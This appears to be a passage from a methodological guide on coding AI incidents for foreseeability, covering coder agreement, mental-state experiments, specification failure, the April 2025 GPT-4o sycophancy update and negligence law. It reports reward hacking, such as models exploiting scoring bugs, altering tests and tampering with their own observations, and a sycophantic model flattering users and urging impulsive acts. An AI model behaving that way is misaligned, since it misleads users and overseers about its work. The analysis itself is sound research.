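Krippendorff's alpha is usually close to kappa when there are two coders and unordered categories. For the two sets of 100 incidents above, it is about 0.25 and 0.68. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders and allows for incidents that some of them didn't code, which suits a large project where several people each code part of the database.

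No score is good enough for every purpose, and the conventional thresholds conflict. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's standard, under which an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. On the scale that MIT uses for kappa, 0.65 is "substantial", so a researcher who uses that word should also give the number.

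### Agreement in studies of AI incidents

No published study appears to show how often independent coders agree on whether an AI harm was foreseen, foreseeable or a surprise. The available figures cover related judgements, such as what went wrong or whether somebody meant to do harm.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two coders independently annotated a random sample of 150 before discussing their answers. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated, such as malicious use or an unreliable system. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marks a plausible worst case when reports can't confirm whether the harm fully happened. The researchers treat any finding that relies on the failure modes as provisional.

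Their coders agreed least where the boundaries between categories are contested, such as the one between improper and malicious use. That distinction depends largely on what the user was trying to do, so a case in which a pupil makes a humiliating fake image of a classmate and says it was a joke might reasonably go in either category. Agreement was also low on the worst-case flag, which requires a coder to judge whether the evidence is good enough to settle a question. Choosing "unclear" in a foresight codebook requires much the same judgement.

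MIT's pilot study included intent, but its design provides little evidence of how well people agree on it. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified 10 incidents, one from each of seven areas of risk and a second from each of the three most common areas. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. For the causal taxonomy, MIT used raw agreement and pooled each incident's ratings for entity, intent and timing, giving 30 ratings in total.

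Including timing ratings inflates the pooled agreement score. Most incidents involve systems already in use, so the answer is nearly always "post-deployment" and reviewers will rarely disagree. Suppose they agreed on 24 of the 30 ratings (80%), including all 10 for timing. They would have agreed on 14 of the remaining 20, so their agreement on intent could be anywhere from 4 to 10 out of 10. Even if intent were scored separately and they agreed on 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%.

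MIT also told the reviewers to use only the incident reports and to ignore anything else they knew. This allows a fair comparison with a language model that sees the same text, but it means the reviewers were coding how journalists presented intent. If every article about a chatbot calls its behaviour a glitch, two careful reviewers will probably both choose "unintentional". They would agree but be wrong if a company email in a court file showed that the behaviour was intended.

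CSET's annotations could provide a better figure. Two people classified each incident separately, and the AI Incident Database publishes the classifications by annotator, so anyone could calculate how often the two agreed on whether someone had developed or deployed the AI to do harm, but nobody appears to have published the result. It might overstate agreement, because CSET reviewed the annotations before releasing them and may have removed some disagreements. The answer is also "no" for most incidents, so raw agreement could be high even if kappa was low. Even perfect agreement on this question wouldn't show whether coders can agree on which harms were foreseeable.

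Paeth and colleagues report that CSET's repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. Simple questions about an incident's setting helped by drawing annotators' attention to the same details. The researchers attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Those differences are likely to matter more for foreseeability, where coders have to imagine what a careful company would have done.

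Engineers can agree very well about technical causes. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of 156 failures in a service that runs AI models, then settled their disagreements and revised the rules. In a later check on 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The raters chose among four types of cause, such as an infrastructure failure or a badly configured model, and did not have to infer what a manager had been thinking.

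Some other ways of checking codes don't measure independent agreement. For *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), one curator made or settled the initial codes for 487 incidents, and a second person then inspected them all. This catches obvious mistakes, but people who can already see an answer are more likely to accept it. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two researchers coded whether each harm was intentional. They trained on 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Consensus may well improve such codes, but a user who sees only the final codes can't tell which ones the researchers initially disagreed on.

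### Telling states of mind apart

Legal researchers have tested a closely related skill, recognising the mental states in the *Model Penal Code*. For *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen and colleagues wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John who causes some harm. They started from 30 basic plots, such as John leaving planks on a bike trail where two cyclists crash. Each plot had five versions, which differed only in the wording about whether John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. Nine criminal law professors read all 150 stories and identified the intended state of mind 84% of the time.

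Members of the public did much worse with the middle categories, even with the definitions in front of them. Each person read 30 stories, with only one version of each plot. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, give the success rates:

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

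These rates measure accuracy, not agreement. If every reader mistook a reckless John for a knowing one, they would all agree and all be wrong. But low accuracy usually comes with disagreement. If two coders were each right 84% of the time, like the professors, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only a little over 70% of the stories.

People also had trouble treating knowing and reckless conduct differently. In another experiment by Shen and colleagues, participants rated how severely John deserved to be punished, without seeing the legal definitions. Their average ratings for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 plots, and in one of those they rated reckless conduct as deserving more punishment.

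This helps the four-category scheme, because its "foreseen and accepted" category includes both knowing and reckless conduct. Coders still have to separate recklessness from negligence, and the 48% success rate for negligence suggests this could be hard too.

Earlier experiments disagree about how hard it is to tell levels of culpability apart. Shen and colleagues describe one by Severance, Goodman and Loftus, in which 46 students ranked four versions of each story by how much punishment they deserved. The students could reliably separate only the extremes, intent and negligence, and legal definitions didn't help. Robinson and Darley found that people's punishments rose with each step from faultless to knowing. But the differences were obvious to their participants because they saw all the versions of a story together and in order, which a coder reading a single incident can't do.

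In these experiments, readers learned what John knew directly from the stories. In a typical reckless version, they read explicitly that he is aware of a substantial risk. Incident coders have to infer awareness from emails, test results and silence, which should make the task harder. They also have advantages, since they can train together, discuss practice cases and spend half an hour on a file. The professors' results show that expertise helps, but even they were wrong about one story in six, although the answer was almost explicit in the text.

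After experiments with more than 1,600 further participants, Ginther and colleagues also concluded that even small changes in phrasing can significantly alter people's judgements. The original definition of recklessness said that a person "consciously disregards" a risk. Ginther and colleagues removed this phrase because it could wrongly suggest that someone acting knowingly does not disregard a risk. Their revised definition says only that the person is aware of a substantial risk.

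The list of options also affects which one people choose. Mott and Solomon found in *Contrasting Guilty Minds* that mock jurors were less likely to say someone had caused harm "knowingly" when "recklessly" was also available. If the same thing happens with incident codes, adding a category for missed harm could reduce the number of harms that coders call foreseen, even with the same evidence. A researcher who moves from a two-category scheme to a four-category one should therefore recode all the old incidents from scratch, not just split up the "unintentional" ones.

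### Judging preventability and risk

The closest parallel to coding foreseeability may be a medical review of a hospital death. A doctor who already knows that the patient died reads other people's notes and judges whether better care would have prevented the death. Hayward and Hofer's 2001 study of such reviews is subtitled "Preventability Is in the Eye of the Reviewer".

Incident coders also compare real conduct with an imagined standard, but with less guidance. Doctors have a common training and published guidelines for many treatments, while nobody has settled what counts as careful testing for a new kind of chatbot. Foreseeability also differs from preventability. For example, the death of a patient who arrives with an incurable disease can be foreseeable without being preventable. Coders will therefore give different answers if the codebook uses the word "avoidable" instead of "foreseeable".

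Experts can also disagree when they judge potential harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. The study measures reliability as the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, rather than differences between raters and other error. That share was only about 27% across all the ratings, 16% for the likelihood of harm, and 19% for its severity.

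The experts disagreed systematically. When one gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one, because they held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Coders could easily disagree about foreseeability in the same way, because they may apply different standards of care, and more training on the facts of the case won't resolve that.

### Language models as coders

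A language model can code thousands of incidents in the time a person takes to code a few, and researchers usually check its work by comparing its codes with people's. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify what people and organisations had done to repair the harm in 1,060 incidents. On a sample of 200, the model's answers matched human labels 87% of the time for the type of action and 79% for the people or organisations involved. The study reports these figures as accuracy, which assumes the human labels are correct.

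Human labels are usually a reasonable standard for facts stated in an article. An article normally states whether a company promised refunds, but it often doesn't state whether the managers foresaw the harm, so people and models may both rely on its tone. A model that perfectly reproduced the human labels would then also reproduce the human guesses.

Comparing a model with a human consensus can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of the incidents. If discussion always leads them to the right answer when they disagree, their consensus will be correct 96% of the time. A third person with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are also independent, will match that consensus on about 78% of the incidents. That is 10 percentage points higher than the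 agreement between the two reviewers, even though the third person is no more accurate than either of them.

MIT made this kind of comparison in its pilot and found that all eight models comfortably exceeded the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, which covers intent. The models may be very good at the task, but part of their lead could come from comparing them with a consensus. MIT could test them fairly by comparing how often each model agrees with each reviewer's original answers to how often the reviewers agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) follows this approach, treating agreement between pairs of people as the ceiling. One model-person pair in that study had a kappa of 1.0, but the researchers suspected that answers had leaked during the rating and didn't rely on the result.

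MIT also measured self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when it codes the same incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 94% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%. A low score is a problem because rerunning the software would change the published data. But a program that labelled every incident "unintentional" would score 100%, so a high score shows only that the model is stable. Haiku had the lowest average consistency, yet it was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

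Better instructions improved the models' scores. At first, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on EU risk levels less than chance would predict. MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications, then tested them separately and together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. It plans to keep a separate set of human-coded incidents for future checks.

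Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, including the same news coverage. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, although people who read the same newspapers can share mistakes too.

A better test of accuracy would use incidents where later documents settled what the company knew. The researcher gives the model only the early news reports and compares its answer with what emerged in court or in an official inquiry. Sometimes the right answer will be "unclear" because the early reports didn't contain enough evidence. In those cases, a model that confidently answers "foreseen" should lose marks even if the answer turns out to be right. The test needs incidents that the model didn't learn about in training. Cases that reach court are unusual, so high accuracy on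 them wouldn't guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere.

### Improving low agreement

The researcher should first find out where the coders disagree. If they name different decisions or cut-off dates, they aren't judging the same thing, and the codebook needs a clearer rule for choosing them. If they disagree about whether anyone in charge read a warning, they may need more evidence. If they accept the same facts but disagree about what a careful company would have done, the codebook needs a more specific standard of care. In the six-question procedure, each coder records where they stopped, so the researcher can calculate agreement for each question as well as for the final code.

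Default rules can hide disagreement between coders. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents have almost no evidence, and both coders follow the codebook and mark them "unclear". They agree on 24 of the other 40. Raw agreement is again 84%, but only 60% for the incidents that required a judgement about foresight. A default of "unintentional", which Hoffmann uses for borderline cases, would have the same effect. Researchers should report agreement separately for incidents where at least one coder found enough evidence to choose a substantive code.

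After revising the rules, the coders need to test them on new incidents, because agreement on the old ones will almost certainly rise now that the coders have discussed them. Researchers should also report the agreement from before the discussion, as Jiao and colleagues did, since it shows how well the codebook works for people who haven't talked to each other.

Adding coders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In the mental health study, the reliability score for the likelihood of harm was 0.16 for one expert and 0.37 for the average of three. A standard formula, which assumes that further experts would be similar, implies that reaching 0.80 would take about 21 experts, more than most projects could afford. Averaging would also hide the experts' real difference of opinion about what AI should do.

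Category codes can be combined by majority vote, much as numerical ratings can be averaged, but this helps only if coders are right more often than not. If three coders each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and err independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the rule is misleading, the majority will be right 35% of the time. It is usually worth fixing the rule before paying for more people to apply it.

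Coders' background knowledge may matter more than the number of coders. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI incidents with a new taxonomy. On average, their tags overlapped by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third, and the study concludes that coders need guidelines. When coding foresight, a lawyer and an engineer might each notice evidence that the other misses, so it makes sense to train them together before they code separately.

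Another option is to merge categories that coders can't tell apart. According to the ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds*, Shen and colleagues suggested that lawmakers might improve jury instructions, redefine knowing and reckless conduct, or abandon the distinction. Incident researchers can do the same, as long as they can still answer their research question. In the coin-toss example, combining foreseen and missed harm would raise kappa from 0.68 to 1, but the data could no longer show whether companies knew about the dangers.

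If coders agree about what the company knew but not about what it should have known, merging "missed harm" and "surprise" into "not foreseen" is safer than keeping them separate. If they agree only about what it should have known, the researcher can drop the field for actual foresight and keep the one for foreseeability.

Some disagreement will remain, and the published data should show it. The researcher can release each coder's answers with a short note on why they differed, and give totals as ranges. In the first example, when foreseen harm was rare, both coders called 4 incidents foreseen and at least one of them called 20 foreseen. It is more honest to report "between 4 and 20" than 12, even though each coder counted 12. If a comparison between two companies holds at both ends of the range, the disagreement doesn't affect it much, but if the comparison reverses, the researcher shouldn't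 rank the companies.

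## Using the code to diagnose specification failure

Engineers often search incident records for specification failures, in which a system did what its objective rewarded but not what its designer wanted, hoping to learn how to write better objectives. But a record of what the system did rarely shows what the designer wanted. The same harmful output can occur because the designer overlooked a side effect or because the designer knew about it and didn't mind. A foresight code helps tell these cases apart.

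### Objectives that leave something out

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, and rewards it with 10 points for delivering the box, minus 1 point for each step:

reward = 10 − number of steps

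The direct route takes 6 steps but knocks over a vase. A detour takes 8 steps and leaves the vase standing. The designer would give up 20 points to save the vase, but forgot to include the vase in the formula.

| Route | Steps | Reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, vase broken | 6 | 4 | 4 − 20 = −16 |
| Detour, vase intact | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The robot breaks the vase because it loses no points for doing so, while the detour would lose it 2 points. Any penalty above 2 points would have changed its route. But a real room contains countless things worth protecting, and the designer would have to think of each one.

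*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a similar robot and vase to introduce *negative side effects*. An objective that covers only one task implicitly treats everything else as unimportant, so a system may do great damage for a tiny gain. The paper distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an easy way to score highly that defeats the purpose of the task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. If its designer noticed that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewarded bleach consumption, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. The bleach reward is a bad measure of the task itself, unlike the vase robot's objective, which measures the task correctly but omits the vase.

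Researchers can measure both problems when they know exactly what the designer wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid-based games with a reward visible to the agent and a hidden score for how well the agent meets the designer's real aim. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these games to language models. In a side-effect game, where the agent can push a box somewhere it can't be retrieved, GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden score. In a game about watering tomatoes, where the agent can alter its own view so that dry plants look watered, the same model averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score.

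The prompts didn't explain the aim of either game, so some of the low hidden scores may reflect confusion. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in several of the games, the visible reward rose while the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell.

Nobody keeps a hidden score for a commercial product, so a coder has to infer what the designer wanted from documents and conduct.

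### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its objective is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. The reward function was correct throughout, but following the bot and finding the right order had earned the same reward in training.

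An investigator with access to the training set-up can check how the reward function would have scored the harmful behaviour. A high score suggests that the specification was at fault, and a low one suggests that the system learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen together. Some cases are also hard to classify. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses the term reward hacking for a model that identified pneumonia by recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. But if the diagnoses in its training data were correct, the fault was in what the model learned, not in the objective.

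A foresight code for goal misgeneralisation should be based on the training conditions rather than the objective. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields against them after they were gone, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem. If a developer plans to run a system for much longer than its training episodes lasted, a coder can reasonably expect the developer to have tested longer runs first.

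### Missed side effects and conflicts of interest

Now suppose the vase belongs to a neighbour and the robot's designer doesn't care about it. The reward function is the same, so the robot still breaks the vase. But this designer values the direct route at 4 and the detour at 2, the same values the reward function assigns, so nothing is wrong with the specification from the designer's standpoint. The neighbour has lost something worth 20 points so that the designer could save two steps. This is a conflict between the designer's aims and the neighbour's interests.

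Better specification methods would help only the forgetful designer. A tool with a prompt for every object in the room would remind that designer to include the vase, but the indifferent designer would still leave it out. To protect the neighbour, somebody has to change the indifferent designer's incentives, for instance by charging for breakages.

Amodei and colleagues come close to this point when they describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, costs that fall on other people. They also define accidents as "harmful and unexpected" results, which excludes harms the designer expected. Shah and colleagues likewise say that specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, involves a flaw that "the designers did not foresee". A coder who sees only the broken vase can't tell whether it meets either condition.

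A foreseen harm can still be a specification failure, though. A designer may know that an objective is flawed and want a better one, but not know how to write it. Amodei and colleagues discuss objectives that take too much effort to check often, such as how happy a user would be after spending hours examining the result. The designer might settle for whether the user looks happy at first glance. If this substitute causes harm that the designer expected, the designer accepted that harm, but a better method of specifying the objective would still help.

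A more reliable test is whether the designer would have changed the objective if they had known about the effect, and whether they changed it once they found out.

| When the designer learned of the effect | What it did | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| After the harm | Changed the objective promptly | Specification failure |
| After the harm | Kept the objective despite a workable alternative | Conflict of interests that the designer hadn't noticed |
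| Before the harm | Had no workable alternative, but adopted one when it appeared | Specification failure, knowingly accepted |
| Before the harm | Kept the objective despite a workable alternative | Conflict of interests |

What a designer did later is evidence, but not proof, of what it would have done earlier. A company may change an objective only because journalists have noticed the harm, so a change is more convincing if the company made it before any publicity or lost money by making it. Whether a designer would have accepted an alternative also depends on how much it would have had to give up. A designer who values a vase at 20 points will accept a detour of 2 extra steps but not one of 30. Calling an alternative "workable" therefore involves a judgement about how much is too much to give up, so the coder should record the amount.

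### Organisations with several intentions

An organisation may not have a single set of wishes to compare with its objective. The engineers who write a reward function may want honest answers, while the product team wants people to come back every day. If half the company would have changed the objective and the other half would have kept it, the test seems to have no answer.

The coder can still apply the test without assuming a collective mind, because somebody has to approve the objective or the product trained on it. The coder can ask who had the authority to change it, what those people knew and what they did, as with the rule on whose foresight counts. Some staff at X-corp, the invented company in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, objected to a profitable strategy, but the decision to keep it points to a conflict of interests, which the taxonomy calls "willful indifference". The coder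 can record the dissent in a note.

This reply is weaker when nobody decided on the objective as a whole. Several teams might each add a reward signal without anyone considering the combined effect. The coder can then judge the decision to release the finished system, since somebody usually has to approve the release.

### CSET's specification field

Existing incident data can't separate missed side effects from conflicts of interest. In CSETv0, annotators labeled the causes within the AI system for 100 incidents. They chose "specification" for 45 incidents, "robustness" (failures due to changes in the system's surroundings or inputs) for 35, and "assurance" (inadequate monitoring or control) for 16, and marked 22 as unclear. The total exceeds 100 because one incident can have several causes.

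According to the AI Incident Database, "specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match the "true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". The label can therefore apply when the system served one party's intentions but not another's. Suppose a vendor knows that its hiring tool favours men and sells it to an employer who wants a fair one. The vendor is content with how the tool behaves, but the label still applies because the employer intended something else. The label also covers goal misgeneralisation, because the definition doesn't mention the system's objective.

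Combining this field with CSETv0's intent field doesn't solve the problem. The intent field marks 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, so at least 17 of the 45 specification incidents must be accidents, but the accident label doesn't show whether the designer had accepted the risk.

A coder with only news reports may be unable to identify even the technical cause. The annotators who worked with Pittaras and McGregor listed an average of 3.78 known or potential technical causes per incident. A researcher could keep CSET's label and add two fields, one recording whose intentions the system frustrated and the other recording whether that party changed the objective after learning of the problem.

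### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company trained and tested the update.

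OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they carry 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings carry more than about 43% of the weight, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

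The coder judges OpenAI's decision to launch the update, made by 24 April, when the rollout began. The harm is that the update made ChatGPT reinforce users' harmful beliefs and impulses, and neither the primary reward signal nor the pre-launch checks prevented this.

**Intent.** Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in the *New York Times*. Four said that people who tried this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, in lawsuits filed in October 2026, cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and choosing a version that users return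 to doesn't prove that anyone chose flattery to bring them back. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. On this evidence, the coder should not record the harm as intended.

**Knowledge.** OpenAI says its automated tests of the model generally looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and launched. This account suggests the people in charge knew something might be wrong but not what it was.

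Hill and Valentino-DeVries, by contrast, report that a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH "off". Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch read those messages, they knew about the danger and accepted it. The article says that performance metrics outweighed these concerns, but it doesn't establish that the decision-makers read the channel.

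A coder can be confident that the harm was foreseeable, even without knowing exactly what managers had read, because a careful company could have found the problem. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had people researching related problems, but its launch process did not yet include sycophancy tests.

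| Question | OpenAI's account alone | With the employees' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI aim at the harm? | No evidence that it did | Suggestive evidence, but not enough |
| Is there evidence that it knew? | Not enough | Yes, but it conflicts with OpenAI's account |
| Is there evidence that it did not know? | Yes, though from an interested party | Yes, but it conflicts with the employees' accounts |
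| Was the harm foreseeable? | Yes | Yes |
| Overall code | Foreseeable but missed | Unclear, but not a surprise |

The additional evidence makes the code less definite but more accurate, because a coder who relied only on the company's account would have accepted its claim that it missed the problem.

OpenAI's response to the launch supports a diagnosis of specification failure. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also said that the company was revising its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would change the objective in a way that withdrawing the model doesn't. OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well on daily use, which suggests that it hadn't wanted engagement above all else. However, its most vocal users hated the update,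 so withdrawing it may also have been good business.

The choice of a replacement is harder to explain as an oversight. OpenAI reverted to its March version, called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged in a post that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A coder could therefore record the decision to keep GG as "foreseen and accepted", at least for the milder flattery. It is less certain that managers also foresaw the danger to vulnerable users, but OpenAI's account of 2 May linked this kind of behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance.

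Keeping GG looks more like a trade-off than a specification failure, because OpenAI knew about the flattery and had an older model it could have used. But OpenAI may have expected to fix the problem soon without giving up the improvements. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Two months later the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that the pressure to increase use continued after the company understood the risk, though it doesn't establish what OpenAI wanted in April.

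Internal records could settle both diagnoses. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The most useful documents would show who read the Slack channel before the launch, how the reward weights changed afterwards, and whether anyone rejected a less flattering model because people would use it less. Rejecting a model for that reason would point to a conflict of interests.

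### Repeated reward hacking

Once researchers have documented a type of reward hacking, a new example may be surprising only in its details. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that bad objectives have common causes, such as measures that capture only part of the task. Evidence of reward hacking has since accumulated quickly. METR, which tests advanced AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed awareness that users didn't want this.

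Explaining the designer's wishes more clearly did little to reduce reward hacking. In figures Rogero reproduces, the model hacked 80% of the time with METR's original prompt and just as often when asked not to cheat. None of the four alternative prompts reduced the rate below 70%. In June 2026, the coding-software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. It judged that the model had found a known answer, instead of working one out, in 63% of the successful solutions. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often, but a developer can no longer be surprised when a coding agent exploits weak tests.

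OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Rogero explains that a reward model OpenAI had created to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers with such creatures more highly. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which reinforced the pattern.

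No sensible tester would have looked for goblins in particular, but a reward model that favours an irrelevant feature is a well-known problem. Comparing word frequencies between versions could have revealed the habit without anyone having to guess the word. A coder should therefore describe the problem as a style reward that favours an irrelevant feature, with no check to detect it. The problem was foreseeable at that level of detail, although reasonable care may not require much effort to prevent a harmless quirk.

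A known type of failure, like a harm, has to be described specifically enough to suggest a precaution. "Coding agents alter the tests that grade them" suggests keeping the tests where the agent can't change them, whereas "AI systems exploit flawed objectives" gives a developer little idea of what to check.

As developers learn more, they will more often foresee the same technical failure than miss it. A company that trains a coding agent on automated tests in late 2026 knows that the agent may learn to cheat. Rogero finds no solution that remains reliable as models become more capable. If the company goes ahead and the agent cheats in a way that harms a customer, the company foresaw and accepted the harm. The case may still be a specification failure, because the company would probably prefer an agent that solved the problem and would adopt better tests if it had them.

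A familiar type of failure can do far more damage than anyone expected. For instance, Anthropic judged that incidents involving its agents in 2026 were more severe than the behaviour it had reported before, but not "categorically new failure modes". Here the coder should record the type of failure as foreseeable and note separately whether the developer could have anticipated the scale of the damage.

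## What the code can show about negligence

A company can be negligent without having foreseen the harm it caused. To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and that the breach caused the injury. English judges established in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) that defendants are held to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, even if they followed their own best judgement. Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and heard repeated warnings that it could catch fire, but said "he would chance it". After the cottages burned down, his lawyers argued unsuccessfully that he had acted honestly and shouldn't suffer for lacking great intelligence.

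The field for foreseeability is therefore more relevant to an ordinary negligence claim than the field for actual foresight. But foreseeability alone doesn't prove negligence, because a reasonable developer might have seen the danger and still gone ahead.

### Duty, breach and the scope of liability

Judges, not juries, usually decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In Florida, a duty arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", as the state's supreme court put it in 1992. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty, and foreseeability bears on whether the defendant breached it, which the jury considers, rather than on whether the duty exists. In a close case, a developer in Florida can ask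 the judge to dismiss a claim because nobody could have foreseen the danger, while under the *Restatement* that question would normally go to the jury.

The *Restatement* tests for breach by comparing the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm with the burden of preventing it. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter isn't liable for the toe. Likewise, a company's failure to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal users doesn't make it liable for bad tax advice from the chatbot.

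English and Commonwealth courts ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable. In 1951, engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the engineers could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, but could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways. In 1961 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the case, held that the foreseeable fouling wasn't enough to make the ship's operator liable for the fire.

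Five years later, the Privy Council found the same operator liable for the same fire. The owner of two ships under repair at the wharf had also sued, and this time the evidence showed that a fire was possible, though only in exceptional circumstances. The court held that a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk when stopping the spill would have cost nothing. Lord Reid said the wharf's owners might have avoided proving that a fire was foreseeable because their own men had been welding above the oil, and the operator could have replied that they should have foreseen it too. Coders who rely on court judgments should therefore consider that a finding on foreseeability depends partly on what the parties chose to prove.

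The exact course of events doesn't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys went in with a lamp, which fell down the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the workers could have foreseen a child getting burned by a lamp, and the House of Lords held that the boy's burns were the same type of harm.

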